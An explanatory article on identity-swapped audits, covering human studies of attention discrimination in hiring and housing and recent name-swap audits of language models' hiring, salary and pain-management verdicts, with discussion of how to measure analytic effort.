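# Identity-swapped audits of how much analytic effort language models spend on evidence

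## What is an identity-swapped audit, and why measure effort as well as the verdict?

An identity-swapped audit is an experiment that gives a language model the same evidence several times and changes only the stated identity of the person or source behind it. The evidence might be a job application, a scientific manuscript or a witness statement. The words that convey the identity, called the identity cue, might be a name, an occupation, a degree, an employer or the name of the AI system that produced the work. Most of these audits compare verdicts, meaning the scores, choices or recommendations the model gives. A few also compare effort, which covers how long the model reasons, how many points in the evidence its response addresses and whether it checks anything.

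Suppose a model reviews the same two-page report on a city's new bus lane twice, under two different author names, and gives it 6 out of 10 both times. In one review, the model recomputes the average time saved from the report's own table and includes a question about why the Sunday figures are missing. In the other, it paraphrases the abstract and adds that more data would be welcome. An audit that recorded only scores would find no difference between the names. A single pair of reviews proves little, since a model's reviews of the same text can vary in care even under the same name. But if the pattern held over many reports and many repeats, the model would be examining the work under one name and only summarizing it politely under the other.

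### The résumé experiment

The logic of an identity-swapped audit comes from correspondence audits, in which researchers send applications from fictitious people and vary a detail such as the name. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. For most advertisements they chose two stronger and two weaker résumés, then randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race behind each, since a swap can't test the effect of race if the reader doesn't notice it. Some names failed this check, including Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the birth records but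 which many people did not identify as Black.

Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for résumés with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences between the résumés cannot explain the gap. The gap is about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight more years of work experience.

The comparison of stronger and weaker résumés is more directly relevant to effort. A stronger résumé raised callbacks from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for Black-sounding ones. This result is less certain than the main one, because chance could easily have produced the 1.78-point difference between the two gains. A rough calculation from the published rates, treating every callback as independent, gives that difference a standard error of about 1.6 points.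 Sorting the résumés by the callback rate predicted from their contents gave the same pattern with a somewhat larger difference.

If the pattern is real, Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that employers with a large pile of résumés may "simply read no further" once they see a Black-sounding name. Economists now use the term "attention discrimination" for unequal effort to acquire information about people, caused by their group membership. Employers might instead have read every résumé in full but given the credentials less weight. Both explanations predict the same callbacks, so somebody would have had to watch the employers read to tell which was right. Employers also called nobody in 83 percent of the advertisements, which accounts for most of the 88 percent in which they treated the two groups equally. When nobody was called, the callback data can't distinguish an applicant whose résumé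 went unread from one whose résumé was read for ten minutes.

### Paired tests in housing

Tests of the housing market come closer to measuring effort. In a paired test, two trained people of the same sex and similar age, one white and one from a minority, separately ask about the same advertised home, present themselves as equally well qualified and record what happens. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 8,000 such tests in 28 American metropolitan areas. Black renters could make an appointment about as often as white renters, but agents told them of 11.4 percent fewer available units and showed them 4.2 percent fewer, differences that a study counting only appointments would have missed.

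The housing tests also show how much of a raw difference can be noise. In about half of the rental tests, one tester heard about more units than the other, but some of that was luck, since an apartment may have been rented between the two visits. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the share of tests that favoured the minority tester from the share that favoured the white one, and rely mainly on the difference.

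Bertrand and Mullainathan point out, though, that two live testers never match in everything an employer might notice, and that testers know what the study is for, which may affect how they behave. A written file avoids both problems and is also what a language model takes as input. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) took the real applications of 801 people for teaching posts in Texas and made eight versions of each, covering four races and two genders. It asked eight models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. To check that the models picked up the identity cues, it also asked them to name the applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time. Each model summarized the candidate's qualifications before giving a score. A difference in effort might have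 shown up in those summaries, but they were meant to improve the scores, and the main analysis used only the overall recommendation.

### The effort gap

The effort gap is the average signed difference in an effort measure between two identities with the same evidence. For n items, such as n reports:

effort gap = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ E(effort | item i, identity A) − E(effort | item i, identity B) ]

E stands for the average over all the responses the model might give to that one request. An auditor estimates it by sending the request many times. Effort can be any measure, such as the length of the reasoning or the number of calculations checked. If the model spends 400 more, 100 more and 200 fewer units of effort on three reports under identity A than under identity B, the effort gap is 100 units.

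The sign matters because ordinary variation makes some differences positive and others negative, so their absolute sizes would average above zero even if names had no effect on the model. But real effects can cancel in a signed average. A model that puts more effort into A's statistical reports and B's legal ones may show a gap close to zero.

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to randomly assign names to different résumés and compare groups. Separate requests to a model share no memory unless the researcher includes text from earlier ones. An auditor can therefore run every item under both identities, in random order, and attribute any difference beyond chance to the identity cue.

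A gap between the swapped versions shows that the model responds to the cue, but not necessarily to the race, rank or gender the cue is meant to convey. A name can also suggest social class, or simply be unfamiliar. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested the class explanation by comparing callbacks with the education of mothers who gave their babies each name. They found little support for it, but still describe their effect as strictly one of how names sound. Assigning the cue at random also doesn't establish why the model responds to it, or whether it would do so with another task or prompt. Even when the gap is zero, the model may be responding to other traces of race or gender, which a name swap would not detect. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the applications, a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from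 what remained.

### How a language model spends effort

A language model reads and generates text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 1,000-word report is roughly 1,300 tokens.

A reasoning model generates text to work through a problem before it gives its answer. This text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide. Customers pay for these tokens and receive an exact count, but they cannot read the raw reasoning. It may make up most of a response. In a sample record in Anthropic's guide *Steering thinking*, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning.

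Customers can raise or lower the amount of reasoning with an effort setting, which has levels such as low, medium, high and max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the amount of reasoning at any one level still varies with how complex the model takes the request to be. If an author's name influences how much analysis a report seems to need, the reasoning may lengthen or shorten, creating an effort gap even when the setting stays the same.

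Reasoning is only one part of effort. For a model that can open files and run programs, Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* also counts the number of files read and the amount of verification. In long tasks at the low effort setting, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the company's smaller models, is more likely to skip a search or a check. According to Anthropic, the setting barely changes the length of replies from its larger Claude Fable 5.2. Two reviews of equal length may therefore rest on very different amounts of work. Token counts can overstate the work, since a long stretch of reasoning may be repetition.

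Effort also varies by chance. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and Anthropic's *Glossary* defines temperature as the setting that controls this randomness. A model can therefore use 900 reasoning tokens on a report in one run and 1,500 in the next, even when the name is the same. Before auditors interpret a gap, they need to know the noise floor, which is the difference that appears when no meaningful identity has changed. They can estimate it by repeating the same prompt or by using placebo cues, such as swapping one name for another from the same group. A low noise floor doesn't prove fairness, because a model can favour a name consistently. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covered 541,000 judgments by 21 models, found that models with highly repeatable verdicts often had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position.

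### Equal scores and unequal scrutiny

These details matter most where a model serves as an evaluator, grading, reviewing, screening or verifying the work of people or other models. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), models are used this way mainly because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale. The practice has reached scientific publishing. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) supplied reviews written entirely by a model alongside the human ones.

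With a verdict and a measure of effort for each identity, an audit can come out in four ways.

| | Equal effort | Unequal effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal verdict** | No difference on either measure, though both reviews may be equally careless | Same score, but one author's work got a closer examination |
| **Unequal verdict** | Similar amount of work, different conclusion: the cue may have changed how the model weighed what it found | The cue changed both, and the extra work may or may not have caused the different score |

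Scores alone cannot separate the two cells in the top row. The bus-lane report belongs at the top right, and its two scores are equal partly because of what the report happened to contain. If the report's table had contained an arithmetic error, the review that recomputed the average would probably have caught it, and the review that only paraphrased would not. A review can also miss a merit, such as a clever correction for bad weather on page two, if it doesn't get that far.

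Averaging over many reports can hide this completely. Suppose half the reports are sound and half are flawed. Under name A, the model checks each one and gives the sound reports 8 and the flawed ones 4. Under name B, it skims and gives every report 6. The average is 6 for both names, but only A's scores reflect the quality of the work. Under name B, a sound report loses two points and a flawed one gains two. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a milder form of this pattern when better résumés helped applicants with Black-sounding names less. An auditor can look for it by measuring evidence sensitivity, which is how much the verdict changes when the evidence is improved or a flaw is planted in it.

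Effort also affects how useful the feedback is. When two authors both receive a 6, the one who is told that the Sunday figures are missing can add them before the next submission, but the one who receives only a paraphrase doesn't learn what to fix.

A longer examination can be worse treatment. In one of the housing tests that Turner and colleagues describe, an agent refused to meet a black homebuyer until she had talked to a lender, but gave the white tester an appointment without raising the matter. Similarly, a model that checks every figure from an unknown author but accepts a professor's figures unchecked would find more faults in the unknown author's work, even if both made the same number of mistakes.

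A longer review can also be a worse one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants in the AAAI trial found the model's reviews more technically accurate than human ones, but too long and poor at ranking problems by importance. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) notes that the same survey found the model's reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues. So knowing which identity received more effort does not tell us which received the better review. For example, reviews that raise eleven trivial complaints under one name would show more effort by most measures than reviews that identify the one real arithmetic error under the other, even though the latter are better.

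## What have audits of people found about unequal attention to the same evidence?

Bertrand and Mullainathan could only guess how much of each résumé employers had read. Ten years later, for *Attention Discrimination* (2014), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues sent applications under majority and minority names and recorded whether each landlord or employer opened the applicant's details. Employers mostly put less effort into minority applicants, though not for every minority name. Landlords put more effort into minority applicants but still invited them less often.

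### Tracked links and hidden boxes

The first experiment ran in the Czech Republic from December 2009 to August 2010. The economists answered 1,800 online advertisements for small flats, mostly in Prague, and sent each landlord only one email. Each email came from one of three invented men, who had a typical Czech name (Jiří Hájek), Asian name (Phan Quyet Nguyen) or Roma name (Gejza Horváth). Of 50 people who saw the names beforehand, all recognised the first as Czech and the second as Asian, and 82 percent thought the third was Roma.

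Some emails contained only a greeting, a request to see the flat and the applicant's name. Others also linked to the applicant's personal website. Each landlord's link contained a different hidden number, so the economists knew who had clicked. On the website, five boxes covered the applicant's education, occupation, age, marital status and smoking habits. Visitors could open only one box at a time, and the software logged which ones they opened. Every applicant was a single, 30-year-old non-smoker with a steady income.

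When an email gave only the applicant's name, landlords invited majority applicants to a viewing 78 percent of the time and minority applicants 41 percent of the time. When the email included a link to the applicant's website, 41 percent of landlords opened it for a minority applicant and 33 percent for a majority applicant, a difference that would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. Landlords read an average of 1.75 of the site's five facts about minority applicants and 1.29 about majority applicants, counting those who never clicked as zero. Most of that difference comes from whether they opened the site, since landlords who opened it read an average of 4.24 facts about minority applicants and 3.91 about majority applicants. Landlords still invited fewer of the minority applicants whose emails included a link, 49 percent compared with 72 percent of majority applicants.

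The effort gap is clearer for the Roma name than for the Asian name. Of the landlords, 44 percent opened the website of the applicant with the Roma name and 38 percent opened that of the applicant with the Asian name. The Asian-name figure is only five points higher than the one for the majority name, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To test how landlords responded to evidence, Bartoš and colleagues also added a sentence to some emails without a link, saying that the applicant was single, did not smoke and had a steady job. Invitations to minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points when the sentence also mentioned a high-school degree, and by 15 when it mentioned a college degree. Invitations to the majority applicant stayed at 78 percent whatever the email said. This would be expected if most landlords had already decided to show him the flat, but there may also have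 been little room for an increase, because some flats had probably been let before the email arrived.

### Job applications in two countries

In 2012 the economists used the same three names to apply for 274 Czech jobs in sales, customer service and office work. This time the link led to an ordinary résumé, with "learn more" buttons that revealed further details. Employers opened 63 percent of the majority applicant's résumés, 66 percent of the Roma applicant's and 47 percent of the Asian applicant's. Among employers who opened the résumé, 16 percent clicked for more about the majority applicant's education, experience or skills, compared with 6 percent for the Asian applicant. This last difference is based on few clicks and could be due to chance.

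The recorded clicks may understate the gap in reading, because in some firms an assistant prints every application and someone else decides which printouts to read.

In the German experiment, in 2013, the economists answered 745 job advertisements under German and Turkish names, with a résumé link that led to a server error. They counted how often each employer tried the link and whether the employer wrote to ask for the résumé again. Employers clicked at least once for 81 percent of the German names and 75 percent of the Turkish names, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They made an average of 2.81 attempts for the German names and 2.14 for the Turkish ones, and 31 percent wrote back to the German applicants, compared with 19 percent for the Turkish ones. These last two gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

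Asking for a résumé takes effort, but it also shows interest in the candidate. An employer who already leans towards an interview is more likely to ask, so the 12-point gap partly reflects that early preference. Some employers may also have blamed the applicant for the error page. The German experiment can't show how effort and invitations were related, since the economists never sent the missing résumé and did not record invitations. They chose this design because an earlier German study had already found fewer callbacks for Turkish names, and they wanted to waste as little of the employers' time as possible.

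To test a bad sign unrelated to ethnicity, the researchers also had the applicant mention in a quarter of the emails that he had been looking for work for a year and a half. This lowered the share of employers who clicked from 83 to 73 percent, and the share who asked for the résumé again from 27 to 18 percent. Both shares fell for German and Turkish names alike. Some employers may have reacted to the unemployment and also to the carelessness of mentioning it in a first email.

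| Experiment | Name | Opened the link | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech rentals | Majority | 33% | 72% |
| | Asian | 38% | 49% |
| | Roma | 44% | 49% |
| Czech jobs | Majority | 63% | 14% |
| | Asian | 47% | 5% |
| | Roma | 66% | 8% |
| German jobs | Majority | 81% | not measured |
| | Turkish | 75% | not measured |

### When reading is worth the trouble

Bartoš and colleagues explain the opposite results in housing and jobs with a model in which reading takes effort and people read only when it is likely to change their decision.

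Suppose an employer will accept any applicant whose quality is above a threshold R. The employer can't see quality directly, but the name suggests a group, and the employer believes that quality in this group averages μ, with a standard deviation of σ. Reading the résumé gives a noisy signal, y, of the applicant's own quality. The employer's estimate after reading is

estimate = (1 − ξ) × μ + ξ × y

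where ξ, the Greek letter xi, measures attention on a scale from 0 to 1. Closer reading makes the signal less noisy, which raises ξ. (In full, ξ is σ² divided by the sum of σ² and the variance of the noise.)

For example, an employer might set a threshold of 70 points and believe that two groups average 65 and 55. An applicant from each group sends a résumé that gives a signal of 80. If the employer barely glances at the résumés (ξ = 0.2), the estimates are 68 and 60, and both applicants fail. If the employer reads them carefully (ξ = 0.8), the estimates are 77 and 75, and both pass. The employer's belief about the groups creates a gap of eight points between the estimates in the first case and two in the second.

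Older models of statistical discrimination, in which people use group membership to guess at what they don't know about an individual, also combine a group average with a personal signal. But they take the quality of the signal as given. In this model, the employer sees the name and then chooses how closely to read:

choose ξ to maximise Π(ξ) − C(ξ)

Π(ξ) is the payoff the employer can expect from the decision after reading that closely, and C(ξ) is the cost of the reading.

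The simplest version has only two options, to skip the résumé or to read it and learn the applicant's exact quality. If the group average is below the threshold, an employer who skips the résumé rejects the applicant. Reading then pays only if the applicant turns out to be above the threshold, and the gain is the distance above it. If the group average is above the threshold, an employer who skips the résumé accepts, and reading pays only by catching someone who falls short. When quality follows a bell curve, the average gain is the same in both cases:

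value of perfect information = σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

Here z is the distance between the group average and the threshold, in standard deviations. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below it. The value of reading a résumé is about 0.20σ at z = 0.5 but only 0.03σ at z = 1.5. If a gain of at least 0.1σ is needed to justify the effort, reading is worthwhile at z = 0.5 but not at z = 1.5. The further the group average is from the threshold, on either side, the more confident the employer already is and the less likely a résumé is to change the decision.

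Now suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that the effort of reading a résumé offsets one point of gain. With the threshold at 70, as in a selective job market, the employer gains an average of two points by reading a résumé from the group averaging 65, but only 0.3 points by reading one from the group averaging 55. The employer therefore reads the first group's résumés and rejects the second group's unread. About 31 percent of the first group score above 70 and are accepted. Nearly 7 percent of the second group also score above 70, but they are rejected with the rest. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates is 31 percentage points, compared with 24 if the employer read every résumé.

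Another landlord has the same beliefs about the same groups but a threshold of 50. The group averaging 65 is far above it, so the landlord accepts its members without reading about them. The group averaging 55 is close to it, so the landlord reads about each member and turns away the 31 percent who fall short. Lowering the threshold has therefore reversed which group gets more attention. The group with the lower average is still at a disadvantage, because its weakest members are now found and turned away, whereas at the higher threshold its strongest members lost out because nobody read about them.

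More attention can also help the lower group. Suppose the threshold moves to 58, between the two groups' averages, and the effort of reading about an applicant counts as a two-point loss. Reading is now worth 2.7 points for the lower group and 1.4 for the higher one, so the landlord accepts everyone in the higher group unread and reads only about the lower group. As a result, 38 percent of the lower group are accepted, whereas all of them would have been refused without reading.

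The Czech rental results look more like this middle case, although Bartoš and colleagues treat that market as unselective. When landlords knew only the name, they invited 41 percent of minority applicants, which suggests that the average landlord put them slightly below the threshold. Adding a link to the applicant's website raised that rate to 49 percent and cut the gap with majority applicants from 37 to 23 points, though favourable facts on the website may explain part of the change. Whether the market is unselective or a middle case, the model predicts that landlords will read more about minority applicants, because their 41 percent invitation rate is much closer to an even split than the majority applicants' 78 percent.

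The effort gap also depends on how hard résumés are to get and read. An employer would read every résumé if doing so took no effort and none if it took too much, so there would be no gap at either extreme. When résumés are easy to get, making them somewhat harder to get should widen the gap. The German results fit this, as the gap was larger in emails asking for the résumé than in clicks.

An employer who learns an applicant's name only after reading the résumé has already chosen how closely to read it, so the name can still affect the verdict but not the effort spent reading. The experiments did not test this prediction, but it is another reason to remove names from résumés, as public employers in Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden had begun to do by 2014.

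### Other explanations for the gap

Three findings count against curiosity as the reason landlords opened more minority websites, although 93 percent of the landlords had majority names themselves and so might have been curious about minority applicants. The applicant's name made the most difference to whether landlords opened the box about his occupation, which bears on whether he can pay the rent. Opening the website was at least as closely linked to an invitation for minority applicants as for the majority applicant. If curiosity drove attention, employers should also have opened more of the Asian applicant's résumés, but they opened fewer.

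Simple dislike does not explain the results either. A landlord who refuses to have a Roma tenant has no reason to visit the applicant's website after seeing the name. But prejudice can still enter the model by lowering a group's average "quality", which can include how much the landlord, or the neighbours, would like having the applicant there. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016) say in the revised version, published in the *American Economic Review*, that the effort that attention requires magnifies the effect of preferences as well as beliefs. The experiments therefore show that people wanted information before deciding, but not how much of the discrimination came from prejudice.

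A third possibility is that employers find minority résumés harder to interpret, perhaps because they don't know the schools or can't judge the references. They would then learn less from each minute of reading, so they would read less. On its own, though, this predicts that landlords would also read less about minority applicants. It could explain the reversal only if landlords found minority applicants easier to interpret than majority ones, and nothing in the experiments suggests that.

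The names might also have signalled low social status. In a survey of 92 people, respondents associated the Roma name with the least schooling and the worst housing, with the Asian name in between. If status had driven the results, the Roma applicant should have done worst in the job market, but employers opened his résumé more often than the Asian applicant's and were slightly more likely to invite him.

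The results for the Roma applicant also fit the attention model poorly. Employers invited him less often than the majority applicant but more often than the Asian applicant, so the model predicts that they would also read his résumé less than the majority applicant's and more than the Asian applicant's. They read it as often as the majority applicant's, but with 274 applications divided among three names, a modest gap could have gone unnoticed. The Czech experiments also used only one name for each group, so some of the results may be specific to the names Phan Quyet Nguyen or Gejza Horváth.

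Bartoš and colleagues accept that people may follow a habit without weighing the pros and cons each time, and suggest that such habits could have grown out of rules that once worked reasonably well. They also point out that an unconscious bias should show up most in quick, automatic actions such as clicking on a link. In Germany, however, the gap was larger when employers had to write an email.

The weakest part of the evidence that selectivity reverses the gap is the comparison between markets. Landlords and employers differ in more than how selective they are. A landlord worries about rent and damage and may have to deal with a tenant in person for years, while a personnel manager may never see the new employee again. The economists wanted to look for the reversal within a single market by comparing jobs that are hard to get with jobs that are easy to get, but no part of the job market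 had an invitation rate anywhere near 50 percent. The evidence therefore comes from one rental experiment and two job experiments, and nobody varied selectivity alone.

### What landlords write back

Clicks measure effort before a decision, whereas Hanson, Hawley and Taylor (2011), in *Subtle Discrimination in the Rental Housing Market*, examined the effort landlords put into their replies. They used 3,153 pairs of emails to landlords who had advertised in ten cities on Craigslist, an American classified-advertising site. Each landlord received one email from a man with a white-sounding name and one from a man with a Black-sounding name. One landlord asked Tremayne Williams for work and rental references, his address and his social security number, but told Brett Murphy that the flat was available and that the landlord's daughter would show it.

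Most landlords were more even-handed than that. On average, landlords wrote 25.86 words to the white names and 23.70 to the Black names. They were also more likely to greet and thank the white applicant and to describe the flat favourably to him. The share of landlords who did these things only for the white name was 1 to 2.4 percentage points higher than the share who did them only for the Black name. There was no clear difference in how often landlords mentioned fees, employment or background checks.

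Hanson and colleagues call the length of a reply a measure of effort, but they count a missing reply as zero words. An earlier analysis of the same experiment had found that landlords who answered only the white name outnumbered those who answered only the Black name by 4.5 percent of the total. Landlords answered about 54 percent of all emails, so the replies they sent averaged roughly 46 words. 4.5 percent of 46 words is 2.1 words, almost the entire difference of 2.16. Nearly all of the apparent gap in effort may therefore come from whether landlords replied at all. The searches for greetings and friendly phrases have the same problem.

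Landlords who answered both emails offer a better comparison. Of these, 40.2 percent wrote more to the white name and 36.2 percent wrote more to the Black name. Hanson and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5 percent level, but their table gives a p-value of 0.088, and recalculating it from the number of landlords gives the same result. So there is only weak evidence that landlords who replied to both applicants wrote more to the white one.

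Reply speed is no more reliable as a measure of attention. Replies to white names took 7 hours and 9 minutes on average and replies to Black names took 7 hours and 48 minutes, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bartoš and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between their groups, even though landlords and employers clearly read different amounts about applicants from each group.

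### Checking unwelcome results

In the attention model, people decide how much to read before they see the evidence. They may also change their effort once they see which conclusion it supports. The psychologists Ditto and Lopez tested this in 1992 with a fake medical test, according to a short summary by Callahan, a writer on storytelling. People put saliva on a paper strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that green meant they had a deficiency and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result.

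Everyone in that experiment saw the same blank strip, and only whether the result was welcome differed. In another experiment by the same psychologists, people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. An account quoted by Decision Science News, a blog about research on decisions, says that people who disliked the student "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day," while those who liked him kept looking for something nice to say. People seem to treat arguments in a similar way. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe it as widely accepted that people's prior beliefs affect how closely they examine relevant information, and that they scrutinize arguments more when those arguments contradict their beliefs.

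This kind of effort gap depends on the content of the evidence as well as the name on it. A reviewer who admires a professor may recheck an apparent mistake in the professor's paper, hoping it isn't one, but accept the same mistake in a stranger's paper as real without checking. If both papers were excellent, the reviewer might check the stranger's more closely, because good work from a stranger is more surprising. An audit would therefore find more effort spent on the professor's work if it used only flawed papers, and more on the stranger's if it used only excellent ones.

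Extra checking of this sort can be reasonable. Most people who feel well have good grounds to doubt a test strip that indicates they are ill, and waiting another minute is little trouble. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, examine when results like these demonstrate bias, and compare experiments on motivated reasoning against the rules of probability. Someone who expected the strip to turn green because they felt healthy would have waited longer than someone who expected no change, even if neither cared about the answer. Waiting times alone therefore can't distinguish surprise from wishful thinking.

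## What have name and credential swaps shown about models' verdicts?

Changing a person's name usually has little effect on a recent language model's verdict, and the direction of the effect varies. Changing an author's university or stated nationality has had more consistent effects, but that evidence comes from older models.

### Early audits with opposite results

Two audits from 2024 disagreed about which names models favour. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko published a revised version of one, *What's in a Name?*, in 2025. They asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person, such as what to pay for their bicycle, what starting salary to offer them or how likely they were to win an election. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and sent each combination 100 times, for 168,000 responses. Names associated with white men generally received the most favourable numbers, and names associated with Black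 women the least favourable. Five other models, including GPT-3.5, gave similar results.

In the Texas teaching applications, Gaebler and colleagues found the reverse. Across their eight models, women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than White ones. In further tests of GPT-3.5, the pattern remained when they gave the model only the résumé, moved the job to a mostly white school district in West Virginia, or stopped asking for a summary of the candidate before the score.

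The two audits gave the models very different amounts of evidence. Gaebler and colleagues supplied a résumé and an interview transcript, while the simplest prompts from Salinas and colleagues contained little more than a name and an object for sale. When Salinas and colleagues added a relevant number, such as a car's estimated value or a candidate's previous salary, most of the disparities disappeared. Descriptive details without a number had no consistent effect.

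This could mean that strong evidence leaves less room for assumptions about a group, as in the attention model of Bartoš and colleagues, or the models may simply have copied the number. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), two of the four models returned the patient's own pain rating every time the medical case included it. Those two models treated all patients equally without assessing anyone's pain, so Young and Matthews removed the rating from the main experiment.

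### Hiring decisions and salaries in newer audits

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) suggest in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that the direction of the bias changed between generations of models. They showed fourteen models real entry-level job postings with pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name, and asked for a one-word decision on whether to arrange a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

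However, GPT-3.5 is also the model that favoured women and minorities in the teaching applications. The two teams may have used different versions of it, but they also gave it different tasks. One asked for a yes or no about a short profile, and the other asked for a rating of a full application to a particular kind of job, so the model's age can't be the whole explanation.

The averages also don't show how often individual decisions changed. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest racial gap, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs. The size of the gap implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the White-sounding one. Some of the differences may come from particular names, and some from chance. Gao and colleagues treated each answer as fixed because they set the temperature to zero, and they did not report how often answers changed when the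 same prompt was repeated. Answers can still vary at that setting, so it is unclear how many of the 3,643 pairs would have differed if both candidates had had the same name.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, gave higher salary estimates for men than for women on average. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and had each model act both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The gap ranged from 0.98 to 2.82 percent across the ten combinations of model and role. Ethnic differences varied more from model to model.

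This swap changed the descriptions of the candidates as well as their identities. A man's résumé might say "technical lead" where a woman's said "people manager", and an employer could reasonably treat that difference as evidence about their experience. Keita and colleagues therefore gave the male and female versions of each of 300 résumés the same description. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

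### A preregistered test

The best evidence that names now have little effect comes from Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They tested an earlier charitable-aid benchmark's finding that models favour minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalize some of them when ranking them side by side. They put 40 different names on each of twelve job applications, twelve credit files and twelve emergency medical cases. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it and ranked files in groups of four, for a total of 40,726 requests.

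The 36 comparisons planned before data collection covered four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female) in three fields and three response formats. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The reversal between rating and ranking did not appear either.

A null result means little if the audit would have missed a real gap, so the researchers added artificial gaps to some of the rankings. Their analysis recovered 96 percent of the largest gap but couldn't reliably distinguish the two smallest from zero. They also checked whether their data could rule out gaps as large as those in the charity benchmark. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the benchmark's 0.090, and the data narrowly rule out a gap as large as the benchmark's. The data also rule out a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, but not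 in lending or emergency care.

The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their race or gender. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The order effect comes from list position within the rankings, although Young and Matthews later described it as an effect of rating versus ranking.

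In one of the extra checks, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, and Black names scored about 0.4 points lower than White names because the schedule had happened to put the Black names on weaker applications. The gap, which had first looked like a large bias, disappeared once every group had the same applications.

Showing a model otherwise identical applications side by side revealed nothing about its preferences. All five models ranked the four candidates equally every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a detail such as a hobby. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They never described a request with a single application that way, which is a good reason to send each version separately.

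### Pain management

Young and Matthews also found almost no effect of race or sex, in a medical setting where human bias is well documented. Their main evidence comes from 50 cases that a clinical expert wrote for a dataset called Q-Pain. They presented the patient in each case as a man or woman of one of four races, stating the race and sex in one condition and using names in the other. Models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid, and at what dose. The larger of their two studies used these cases plus six that Young and Matthews prepared themselves, and tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some with reasoning on and some with it off.

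None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction within a single configuration, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered the patient opioids more often. The largest difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points. In the median comparison, changing the patient's identity altered the answer half a percentage point more often than sending the identical prompt again.

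The opioid results are less certain. The data can't rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points in how often some models offered an opioid. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered one to the White man at least 95 percent of the time, which left little room for other patients to be offered one more often. Young and Matthews did not preregister the analysis and call it exploratory.

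Responses varied far more between models than between patients. The share recommending the high dose for the White man ranged from 6 to 93 percent across models.

### The choice of names

When an audit uses only one or two names per group, a model's reaction to one name can look like a reaction to the group. In the first of their two studies, Young and Matthews used two White male names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of the other seven groups 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit with Greg Baker alone would have suggested that the model rates White men's pain lower than everyone else's, but the actual difference was tiny and came almost entirely from his name.

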